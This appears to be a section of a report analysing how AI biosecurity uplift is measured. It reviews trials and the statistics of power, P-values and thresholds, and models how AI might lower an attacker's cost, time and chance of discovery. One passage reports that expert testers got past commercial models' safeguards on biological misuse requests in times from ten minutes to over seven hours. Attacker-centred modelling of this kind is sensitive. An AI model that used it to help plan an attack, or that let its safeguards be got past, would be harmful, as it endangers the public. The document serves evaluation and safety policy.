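*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Each participant had two attempts at the task, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

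| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, among those who passed day one | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, among those who passed day two | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts, as reported | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

On first attempts, relative uplift was 3 and absolute uplift was 40 percentage points. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The reported totals after two attempts imply a relative uplift of 1.33 and an absolute uplift of 20 points. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues also write that one additional person in each group succeeded on the second attempt. That would make the internet-only total two of five, one fewer than reported, and would give a relative uplift of 2 and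 an absolute uplift of 40 points.

Either way, relative uplift fell after a second attempt, as the formula predicts. If the true chances per attempt were 20% and 60%, two independent attempts would give 36% and 84%, a relative uplift of 2.3, down from 3 for one attempt. However, five people per group are too few to test the formula. The attempts were also not independent, because an expert gave brief guidance to people who were stuck before they tried again. The control group therefore had human help as well as the internet, so its final success rate is a poor estimate of what novices could do alone.

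The pilot did not report how the two groups' times compared. Some participants said o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work, so AI may raise the chance of success while adding time. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording time to completion in future studies because it doesn't rely on an observer's opinion. They also suggest limiting the time or supplying incomplete materials to make a task harder for people without AI. Such changes could make uplift easier to detect but would also change the baseline.

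### Costs, budgets and deadlines

No published trial of AI uplift on weapons-related tasks appears to have measured money saved. In the Active Site and Los Alamos trials, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants had no budget to manage. Researchers could measure spending by giving participants a budget and a price list, but for now any figure for money saved has to come from modelling.

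A simple model has a fixed cost F, for equipment and preparation, and a cost c for each attempt. If people continue until they succeed:

Expected cost = F + c/p

If a project has a fixed cost of $20,000, and each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the expected cost of reaching a first success is $40,000. If AI raises the chance to 7%, the expected cost falls to about $34,300. The expected number of attempts falls by 29%, but the expected cost falls by only 14% because the fixed cost stays the same.

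Few people can continue indefinitely. With a budget B, the number of attempts they can afford is (B − F)/c, rounded down, and the formula for repeated attempts then gives their chance of success. For a budget of $30,000:

| | Fixed cost | Chance per attempt | Affordable attempts | Success within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $20,000 | 5% | 10 | 40% |
| AI improves each attempt | $20,000 | 7% | 10 | 52% |
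| AI lowers the fixed cost | $15,000 | 5% | 15 | 54% |
| AI does both | $15,000 | 7% | 15 | 66% |

Saving $5,000 on preparation raises the chance of success slightly more than improving every attempt does, even though it makes nobody more skilled. A trial that supplied the equipment would not measure that benefit. The effect is largest near the minimum budget. Someone with $20,000 can't afford even one attempt without AI, but if AI lowers the fixed cost to $15,000, they can afford five attempts and have a 23% chance of success.

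Using AI can also add to the time a project takes regardless of the number of attempts, because people using a commercial model may have to get past its safeguards. AISI measured how long its own expert testers needed to do this for biological misuse requests. They needed 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI expects that novices would need far longer. Trials that switch off the safeguards, as the Active Site trial did, leave this time out.

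A deadline limits the number of attempts, as a budget does. Suppose someone has twelve weeks, needs two for preparation, and has a 5% chance of success on each one-week attempt. They can make ten attempts, which gives them a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI halves the length of each attempt without changing its chance of success, they can make twenty, and their overall chance rises to 64%. Without a deadline, they would eventually succeed either way, and AI would bring the expected date of success forward from week 22 to week 12.

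### When saved time matters

Saving time can raise the chance of success even without a deadline if a longer project is more likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is d each week, the chance of remaining undiscovered for T weeks is (1 − d)ᵀ. Suppose AI shortens a project from 40 weeks to 20. At a 1% weekly chance of discovery, the chance of remaining undiscovered rises from 67% to 82%, a factor of 1.2. At 10% a week, it rises from 1.5% to 12%, a factor of about 8. The same time saving therefore multiplies the chance of remaining undiscovered by a larger factor where detection is better, provided that using AI doesn't itself make discovery more likely.

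The same calculation applies to giving up. If people have some chance of quitting each week, finishing sooner gives them fewer opportunities to quit. AI might also reduce the weekly chance by making the work less frustrating, but the Active Site trial found no sign of this. Attendance, self-reported effort and self-reported frustration were similar in the two groups. Paid volunteers may respond differently from attackers, who would have other reasons to continue or stop.

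Time saved on one task may not shorten the project at all. If two tasks run in parallel and take 10 and 30 weeks, halving the shorter one still leaves a 30-week project. Designing a plasmid in days instead of weeks shortens the project only if the laboratory work has to wait for the design, and AI advice can't make cells grow faster than their biology allows. A well-funded group with no deadline and little risk of discovery may also gain little from finishing a few weeks earlier, unless it uses the time to make further attempts. Someone who would fail anyway, because of a missing skill or an error that AI does not correct, would still fail, but sooner.

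## Setting a threshold for meaningful uplift

An uplift threshold is the smallest effect that a developer or evaluator treats as meaningful and acts on, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Developers and researchers have expressed such thresholds as a ratio, a gain in percentage points, an amount of harm or a description in words. The form matters because the same result can cross one threshold but not another. If AI raises novices' success rate from 1% to 8%, it crosses a threshold of a fivefold increase but not one of 10 percentage points. If it raises the rate from 30% to 42%, it crosses the percentage-point threshold but not the fivefold one.

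### Ratios for written plans

Anthropic set two cut-offs for the trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of acquisition plans by a factor of 2.53. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean an acceptable level of risk, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

The system card gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as an alternative to the ratio of 5, but doesn't define the term. The control group scored 25%, so a ratio of 5 was impossible, since even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the groups' scores, 0.8 was also impossible, because the AI group could score at most 75 points higher. If it means the AI group's own score, that group needed at least 80%, a ratio of 3.2. The trial could have shown that a model had crossed the upper cut-off only if raw uplift has this second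 meaning.

The lower cut-off corresponded to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic judged the result too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model, so it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, without them.

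Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists a ratio of 2.8 simply as the ASL-3 threshold. By then the ratio played little part in decisions about the company's best models. Anthropic uses automated tests to judge whether a model is about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and gives ASL-3 protections to any model that is. It reserves human trials for weaker models that might not need the protections.

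For more advanced threats, the same document uses a count of errors. Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more critical failures in virology protocols written with AI as evidence that the model is below the higher threshold. The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 is well above this cutoff. But at an average of 1.8, about 15% of protocols would contain no critical failures if the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent. The criterion also has no control group, so it measures how good the protocols are and not how much AI improved them.

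### Percentage points and amounts of harm

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, defines an absolute threshold with two conditions. A randomised trial must find that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a complex virus, and a panel of experts must judge AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". Righetti estimates that 1% of these graduates could make such a virus without AI, so meeting the first condition would mean a rise to 11%, a relative uplift of 11.

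The Active Site trial comes closest to the test that the first part requires. The upper end of its interval for the core tasks is a gain of 6.9 percentage points, which is below 10. However, most participants were undergraduates, and they all did harmless tasks separately and used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show that current models are below the threshold.

A threshold can also be an amount of harm. According to Righetti, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines "severe harm" as $100 billion. No trial can measure harm on this scale, so a developer would need a model that converts success rates into attacks, deaths and money. Righetti estimates that crossing both parts of the absolute threshold would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year if developers took no further precautions. He values these deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million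 each.

On that estimate, a model that crossed the absolute threshold would also reach severe harm. But six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 2,000 deaths a year before a model crosses the threshold and 8,000 after. At the same value per death, the increase amounts to about $50 billion in harm, so a model with the same trial result would fall short of severe harm.

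Righetti compares the $100 billion with average annual harm, which accounts for the low probability of an attack. The harm from a single epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, his central estimate, would be about 200 times the $100 billion. Anyone setting a dollar threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to an average year or a single event.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July describes its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. CB-1, for known weapons, covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2, for novel weapons, covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main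 barrier to developing them.

Footnotes make CB-2 more specific. The user is a team with millions of dollars and support from people who recently completed PhDs at leading universities. Perhaps only hundreds of specialists worldwide have the expertise the team would otherwise need. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

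To show that a model had crossed CB-1, researchers would need evidence that people with basic training do significantly better with the model than with 2023 tools, from obtaining a weapon to deploying it. Nobody can safely test this directly, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence, and the threshold doesn't specify how large an improvement counts as "significantly" better. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 models might have crossed CB-1 but that this was highly uncertain. It didn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its tests used stand-in tasks. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, describes Mythos Preview as likely to have crossed CB-1.

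CB-2 calls for a different comparison, between a team with the model and a similar team with a leading specialist. The model would cross the threshold if the first team did about as well as the second. An uplift ratio against an internet-only group can't show whether this has happened, because a team could double its score with AI and still be far behind the specialist's team, while a strong team might need only a small improvement to catch up. If there are only a few hundred suitable specialists, it would also be hard to recruit enough of them for a trial.

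Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the company presented the change as a clarification. The February version covered AI that could significantly help moderately resourced teams create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The May version requires AI to replace a specialist, which is a stricter test than significantly helping a team, but it lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

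### Amazon's study of four domains

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon turned a verbal standard into a statistical rule and applied it to an unreleased model. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. They report 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531.

Participants received a profile of a fictional attacker, including a budget and an objective, and wrote a plan covering each stage of an attack. The nuclear scenario involved obtaining and moving material, not building a weapon. One group worked for six hours with a search engine and returned for four hours on a second day to revise their plans with the model. The other two groups came for only one day. One had only the search engine, and the other used the model from the start.

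The 67 graders didn't know which plans involved the model, and staff had removed accidental references to it. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan, and another expert joined them if their ratings differed widely. The graders rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success, assuming that all earlier stages had succeeded. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

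The main rule required at least one of these metrics to improve for both new and revised plans. The returning group's first-day plans counted in both comparisons, as part of the baseline for new plans and as the starting point for revised ones. Each improvement had to be statistically significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to limit false alarms. With 25 tests, for example, each would need a P-value below 0.2%. Each improvement also had to be at least 10% of the metric's range, which is 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10 or 10 percentage points on a probability.

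| Domain | Participants: model on day two / never / from the start | Instruction rated expert-level | Rated chance of success with the model | Threshold from past plots | Met the main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 / 44 / 46 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

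Only the radiological domain met the main rule. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science. Amazon then updated its content filters and trained the model not to give the kinds of help the study had identified. In follow-up testing, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives no scores or group sizes for that test, so readers can't judge whether the uplift disappeared or fell just below the thresholds.

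The other columns of the table show results for supplementary criteria. All four domains exceeded the requirement that experts rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level. They also exceeded the requirement that at least 70% of AI-assisted plans involve interactive technical instruction, with rates of 96% to 98%. But software counted a conversation as instruction if any one answer contained both an instructional keyword, such as "steps", and a technical one, such as "gram", so an ordinary recipe could count.

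Gupta and colleagues also used a reliability criterion, which compares the estimated chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver a weapon, or nuclear material, with the share of known plots that had got that far. For the estimate, they used the lower of the two expert panels' averages. The threshold is lowest for the types of weapon with which past attackers succeeded least often. A 23% chance of success counts as reliable for a radiological plan, because only 3 of 42 known radiological plots had led to an attack, but it would not count for a chemical or biological plan. The criterion doesn't measure uplift, because it compares AI-assisted plans with past plots instead of with the control group.

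### What Amazon's rule can miss

Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as a relative increase in an attacker's capability, but they test for an absolute one. A rise in the chance of success from 2% to 8% is therefore too small to count, even though the chance quadruples.

The mismatch matters most where success is rare. Technical experts gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, so a gain of 10 percentage points was impossible on that metric. If people without the model had averaged 0.5%, the model would have made success 14 times as likely and still missed the threshold. The biological domain could have met the rule through accuracy or completeness, so the negative result is still informative, but it doesn't rule out a large relative increase in a small chance of success.

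Requiring both comparisons also causes the rule to miss more real effects. Suppose the model improves both new and revised plans, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement. If the two tests are independent, the chance of detecting both is 64%. The loss is probably smaller in practice because both comparisons use the returning group's first-day plans. If that group did unusually well on the first day by chance, the model would look less useful in both comparisons.

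A larger study would not solve the whole problem, because a model may help with only one of the two tasks, writing new plans or revising existing ones. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for new and revised plans in at least one domain. Under Amazon's rule, a model that greatly improves existing plans but does not help write new ones would never count as giving material uplift, even though an attacker could benefit from it.

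Some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the four extra hours of work, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well guards against this, but adding a group that revises with only a search engine would be better. Researchers could then treat a sufficient gain in either the revised or the new plans as crossing the threshold, with a correction for testing both.

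### Working backwards from tolerated harm

A developer could decide how much additional harm it would tolerate, then calculate how much uplift would cause that much harm. Righetti provides the inputs for this calculation in a model of epidemics started deliberately by individuals or groups of up to five people. For each type of person, the model multiplies the number of people by the share able to make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles, the annual rate of attempts, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

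Righetti does not calculate a threshold in this way, but his point estimates for science graduates make a rough calculation possible. There are about 20 million of these graduates, so one percentage point is 200,000 people. If only their success rate changes, then:

Additional deaths a year = 200,000 × 0.33 × (0.03 / 1,000,000) × 0.20 × 2,500,000 ≈ 990

Each additional percentage point therefore adds roughly 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer that would tolerate 100 additional expected deaths a year would set its threshold at 0.1 points, and one that would tolerate 10,000 would set it at about 10 points.

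The calculation treats the 0.33 as the share of people who would get through, although Righetti labels it as the share who would be caught or stopped. The same row gives 67% for biologists with PhDs, and it would be odd if they were twice as likely to be caught. This reading also comes closer to his published results. If the label is taken literally, the 0.33 means that 67% would get through, and a percentage point corresponds to about 2,000 deaths.

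The next table shows how the threshold changes with the inputs for a developer that would tolerate 1,000 additional expected deaths a year. The ranges for the chance of an epidemic and for deaths are Righetti's 90% intervals.

| Assumption changed | Deaths a year per percentage point | Threshold, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 1.0 |
| 67% get past other obstacles | 2,010 | 0.5 |
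| Attempts are twice as common | 1,980 | 0.5 |
| 10% of attacks become epidemics | 495 | 2.0 |
| 40% of attacks become epidemics | 1,980 | 0.5 |
| An epidemic kills 100,000 | 40 | 25 |
| An epidemic kills 10 million | 3,960 | 0.25 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of misuse | 99 | 10 |
| 10% become epidemics, each killing 100,000 | 20 | 50 |
| 40% become epidemics, each killing 10 million, and attempts are twice as common | 15,840 | 0.06 |

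The highest threshold in the table is about 800 times the lowest. A better uplift trial would not narrow that range, because the range comes from uncertainty about attackers and epidemics. Even an uplift of one percentage point, the central threshold, is far too small for a trial like Active Site's to detect.

The central figure could be too high or too low. Multiplying the point estimates for all types of people gives about 4,300 deaths a year without the AI, but Righetti reports 2,000 from simulations that allow each input to vary. Each percentage-point rise may therefore add only half as many deaths. The figure could be too low because AI that helped science graduates would probably help other people too. In Righetti's scenario, the success rate rises from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for people with other backgrounds. Including these gains would add about 60% to the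 deaths from a 10-point rise among science graduates.

Despite this uncertainty, the calculation makes thresholds easier to compare. With Righetti's baseline of 1%, a ratio of 2.8 means a gain of 1.8 percentage points, or about 1,800 more expected deaths a year, and a ratio of 5 means a gain of 4 points, or about 4,000 more. Anthropic applied its ratios to plan scores, so these figures are not estimates of the harm it was prepared to accept. But they show that a seemingly cautious ratio can correspond to many expected deaths, even when success remains rare.

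### The dispute over fixed thresholds

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. Anthropic based its original 2023 policy on "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend setting measurable criteria before collecting data.

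A shared threshold would also make companies' results easier to compare. Claude Sonnet 4 raised plan scores by 17 percentage points, enough to meet the size requirement in Amazon's rule, but Anthropic considered the same result, a ratio of 1.70, acceptable. Gupta and colleagues compared five companies' safety frameworks with American government guidance and found that only Amazon's threshold explicitly depends on whether AI helps people reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.

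These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues chose the 10% and 70% cut-offs for their supplementary criteria after discussions with experts, and they don't derive the main rule's threshold, 10% of the range, from any level of harm. Anthropic attributes its ratios to a threat analysis but doesn't show the calculation. An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if people know it in advance, as with speed limits. The more serious problem is that a precise number can hide how little anyone knows about the harm on either side of it.

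Fixed thresholds also become outdated as the baseline changes. If better ordinary tools raise the control group's score above 36%, even perfect plans can't reach a threshold ratio of 2.8. Keeping the 2023 baseline avoids this, but researchers then need a control group without newer AI. Gupta and colleagues expect their scoring rubrics and threshold values to need recalibration as baselines improve.

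A rule that requires proof of uplift is also biased towards concluding that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Small groups, inconsistent grading, short sessions and poor use of the model all make a real effect harder to find, and giving the model too few resources may do the same. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but estimated that human participants in one biology task had received two to ten times the resources given to the model. With more resources, the model might have scored higher. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its evidence on chemical and biological risks.

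Anthropic avoided this bias with Opus 4 by adding protections when it couldn't rule out the need for them. But if every uncertain result triggers restrictions, developers will sometimes block legitimate biological research for no benefit, and small, imprecise studies will lead to more restrictions than large, precise ones.

Verbal standards let developers weigh all the evidence and adapt to new tests. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that organisations may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties judge whether developers' arguments are adequate. Until third parties do so, a company relying on a verbal standard decides both what its threshold means and whether its model has crossed it.

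A workable compromise is for a developer to fix the population, baseline and outcome in advance, along with a lower cut-off for ruling out meaningful uplift and a higher one for confirming it. Both cut-offs must be achievable on the scale the trial uses, unlike Anthropic's ratio of 5. The developer should treat a result between the cut-offs as unresolved and keep precautions in place while gathering more evidence. When it revises a threshold, it should apply the old and new versions to the same model at least once, so that outsiders can see whether the revision changed the conclusion.

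## When statistical and practical significance diverge

A threshold for meaningful uplift concerns the size of an effect, but researchers often first report whether the effect is statistically significant, meaning that its P-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%. A large study can find a significant effect that is too small to matter, and a small study can miss an effect that matters a lot.

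### What a P-value measures

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a P-value of 0.759 for completing all three core tasks. The researchers tested only for an effect in AI's favour (a one-sided test), so if AI made no difference, about 76% of trials like this one would produce a result at least as favourable to AI.

This doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect. To calculate that chance, researchers would also need to know how likely the result would be if AI did have an effect, and how plausible an effect was before the trial.

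A P-value doesn't measure the size of an effect either, because it also depends on the number of participants. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it. With 10 people in each group, the one-sided P-value is 0.5. With 100 in each group it is about 0.04, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a billion, although AI doubles the success rate in all three cases.

The 5% cut-off can also make similar results look different. The P-value for cell culture in the Active Site trial was 0.059, which is not significant. One more success among the 77 people in the AI group would have lowered it to about 0.04. It would be odd for a judgement about the model's risk to depend on one participant's result.

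Results can combine significance and size in four ways:

| Significant? | Estimated effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Large | On biology test questions, novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it |
| Yes | Small | In the Active Site trial, the median time to pass micropipetting was 3.1 days without AI and 2.0 days with it (P = 0.016) |
| No | Large | In the Los Alamos pilot, 1 of 5 people without AI and 3 of 5 with it finished on the first attempt |
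| No | Small | In the Active Site trial, 77.6% passed micropipetting without AI and 81.8% with it |

Saving one day on a basic skill would hardly change an attacker's prospects in a project lasting months. Tripling the completion rate could improve them a lot, but ten participants are too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. Even the last example doesn't show that the true effect is small, because its 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.6 percentage points to a gain of 16.9.

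### How many people Active Site needed

Before a trial, researchers can calculate its power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For a comparison of two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The value of a depends on the significance level, and b depends on the power. For a one-sided 5% level and 90% power, a is 1.645 and b is 1.282, so (a + b)² is 8.56.

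Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The term in square brackets is 0.153 + 0.241, or about 0.39, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.216², or 0.047. The formula gives about 72 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 75, the number the researchers reported. They aimed to recruit 160 people to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153.

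The calculation was sound, but the expected success rates were far too high. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. From that baseline, a gain of 21.6 percentage points would have required AI to more than quadruple the completion rate. Even at the 12% and 27% rates experts forecast, the trial would have had only about 77% power.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion to 12.3%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. If AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would therefore probably have missed the effect.

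Low power can also exaggerate the effects that a trial detects. With five completions in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13, a relative uplift of 2.6, for a significant result. If the true uplift were 1.9, any significant result against that control group would have overstated it.

When power is low, a non-significant result is only weak evidence against an effect. Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to have no effect or an odds ratio of 2. Learning only that the result was not significant should lower their probability of an odds ratio of 2 from 50% to about 40%. If the trial had had 90% power, the same result should have lowered it to about 10%. The actual counts, four completions with AI and five without, are more informative and would lower the probability from 50% to about 30%.

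### Why rare successes are hard to study

The number of participants needed to detect a doubling of the success rate rises steeply as success becomes rarer. These approximate figures assume the same significance level and power as Active Site's plan.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 90 | 17 | 34 |
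| 10% | 20% | 210 | 21 | 43 |
| 5% | 10% | 470 | 24 | 47 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,500 | 25 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 26 | 51 |

A study's ability to detect a doubling in the success rate depends mainly on how many participants succeed. When success is rare, it needs about 25 successes without AI and 50 with it. The Active Site trial had nine completions in total. With its 6.6% baseline, it would have needed about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling.

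On Righetti's estimates of attacks and epidemics, a rise in the probability of success from 1% to 2% among science graduates could mean roughly 1,000 more expected deaths a year. A laboratory trial of ordinary size would probably miss a rise that small, and no trial is likely to recruit the 5,000 novices needed to detect it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. Such tasks help detect uplift only if many people can finish them with AI. The core sequence in the Active Site trial was nearly that hard for the control group, but the AI group rarely finished it either, so there were too few successes to compare.

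### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model to try to learn more from the same participants. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks vary around a common average. It moves each task's estimate towards that average, generally further when the task provides less information. It also allows for differences in participants' skill.

For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the pooled estimate of relative uplift is 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The pooled estimate is higher because it draws on the individual tasks, where success rates were mostly higher with AI, as well as the nine completions of the core sequence. For a "typical" new task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

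If the model's assumptions are right, very large effects are unlikely, with only about a 2.5% chance that relative uplift on such a task exceeds 2.62. By coincidence, the ordinary interval for the core sequence also ends at 2.62, but that interval covers completion of three tasks and doesn't use the pooled data.

Both a doubling and no effect are well inside the pooled estimate's interval. The upper limit applies to a single task, and modest gains at several steps can multiply into a larger overall gain. Five tasks also give little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks. For example, the models often gave wrong advice on molecular cloning, so the true effect there may have differed from the effect on cell culture. If so, pooling would have hidden some of that difference.

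The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, once they knew that completions were rare. They compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient answer. They describe the average uplift as "likely modest", which is fair for 1.42 but not for every value in the interval.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

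The argument over how to interpret results that aren't statistically significant began with much older models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

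Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Mean gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, though it called the study inconclusive and was unsure whether the increases were meaningful. The gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of AI-written answers, since people using only the internet do not always write down every detail they find.

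OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of outcome, task and participant group and, like Amazon, used the Bonferroni correction. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 combinations. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, a result needed a P-value below 0.1%, instead of 5%, to be statistically significant.

With only 25 people in each condition, an uncorrected test would have 90% power to detect a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is already a large effect. With the correction, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.1%, the gap would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same power.

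Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected the main result for multiple comparisons. He wrote that the correction suits a search through many unrelated comparisons, but that this study had an obvious central question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its paper that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that.

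Marcus's criticism is persuasive, but OpenAI does not report having named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. Choosing it afterwards because it gives a significant result is the kind of selection that the correction for multiple comparisons guards against. In Active Site's study, Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by registering completion of the core tasks as their main outcome. They did not correct their tests of individual tasks, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill.

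Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, they would tend to do better throughout, so the result is less surprising than that figure suggests.

In his most alarming comparison, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in GPT-4's favour would occur about 17% of the time if the model had no effect. "Success" meant scoring at least 8 out of 10 on a written answer, but OpenAI considers only a score of 10 to indicate successful execution of a step. The comparison is therefore a reason for a larger study, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed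 in practice.

The words "at most" are harder to defend than "mild", because the gain of 0.88 is an estimate and the true effect could be larger. If the footnote refers to the experts' accuracy, the 90% interval lies above zero and could extend to almost twice the estimate, or about 1.8 points. OpenAI had no agreed standard for deciding whether a gain that large would still be mild. It also could not show that GPT-4 had no effect, because, as Marcus wrote, failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that none exists.

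### Testing whether uplift is below a limit

Interval estimates avoid much of this confusion because they show which effects remain plausible. To use an interval for a decision, evaluators also need to choose the smallest effect that would matter before they see the data. Amazon's rule required both significance and a minimum estimated size, which screens out trivial effects. But if a model's true effect equals the minimum, the rule would miss it at least half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the minimum as above it.

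In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that AI's effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, the smallest effect that matters, instead of assuming no effect as they would in an ordinary test. They then need evidence that the effect is smaller than the margin, so a small, noisy study can't pass simply by failing to find an effect.

The core tasks in the Active Site trial can serve as an example, with a margin of 10 percentage points, the gain in Righetti's proposed threshold. The observed difference was −1.4 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between trials of the same size, is:

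√[0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 77] = 0.038, or 3.8 points

- Assume that AI raises completion by 10 points. The observed difference is then (−1.4 − 10) / 3.8 = −3.0 standard errors from the assumed effect, and a result at least this low would have a probability of about 0.1%.
- Assume that AI lowers completion by 10 points. The observed difference is then (−1.4 + 10) / 3.8 = 2.3 standard errors from the assumed effect, and a result at least this high would have a probability of about 1%.

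Both probabilities are below 5%, so the trial passes the equivalence test, meaning its data are inconsistent with a change of 10 points or more in either direction. The formula is only approximate with so few completions, but the published 95% interval, from −9.9 to 6.9 points, also excludes changes that large. For safety, only the test against a 10-point gain matters, since AI that hinders novices doesn't make them more dangerous.

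Whether the result passes depends on the margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, it would pass under the formula, which gives a probability just under 5%, but fail under the method behind the published intervals, which puts the corresponding upper limit at about 5.4 points. The same data also can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, since the 95% interval for relative uplift extends to 2.62. Doubling a rate of 6.6% would add 6.6 points, more than the 5.4-point limit, but the true rate without AI could be lower, in which case a doubling would add fewer points. Researchers who chose the margin or the measure after seeing these results could therefore pick one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

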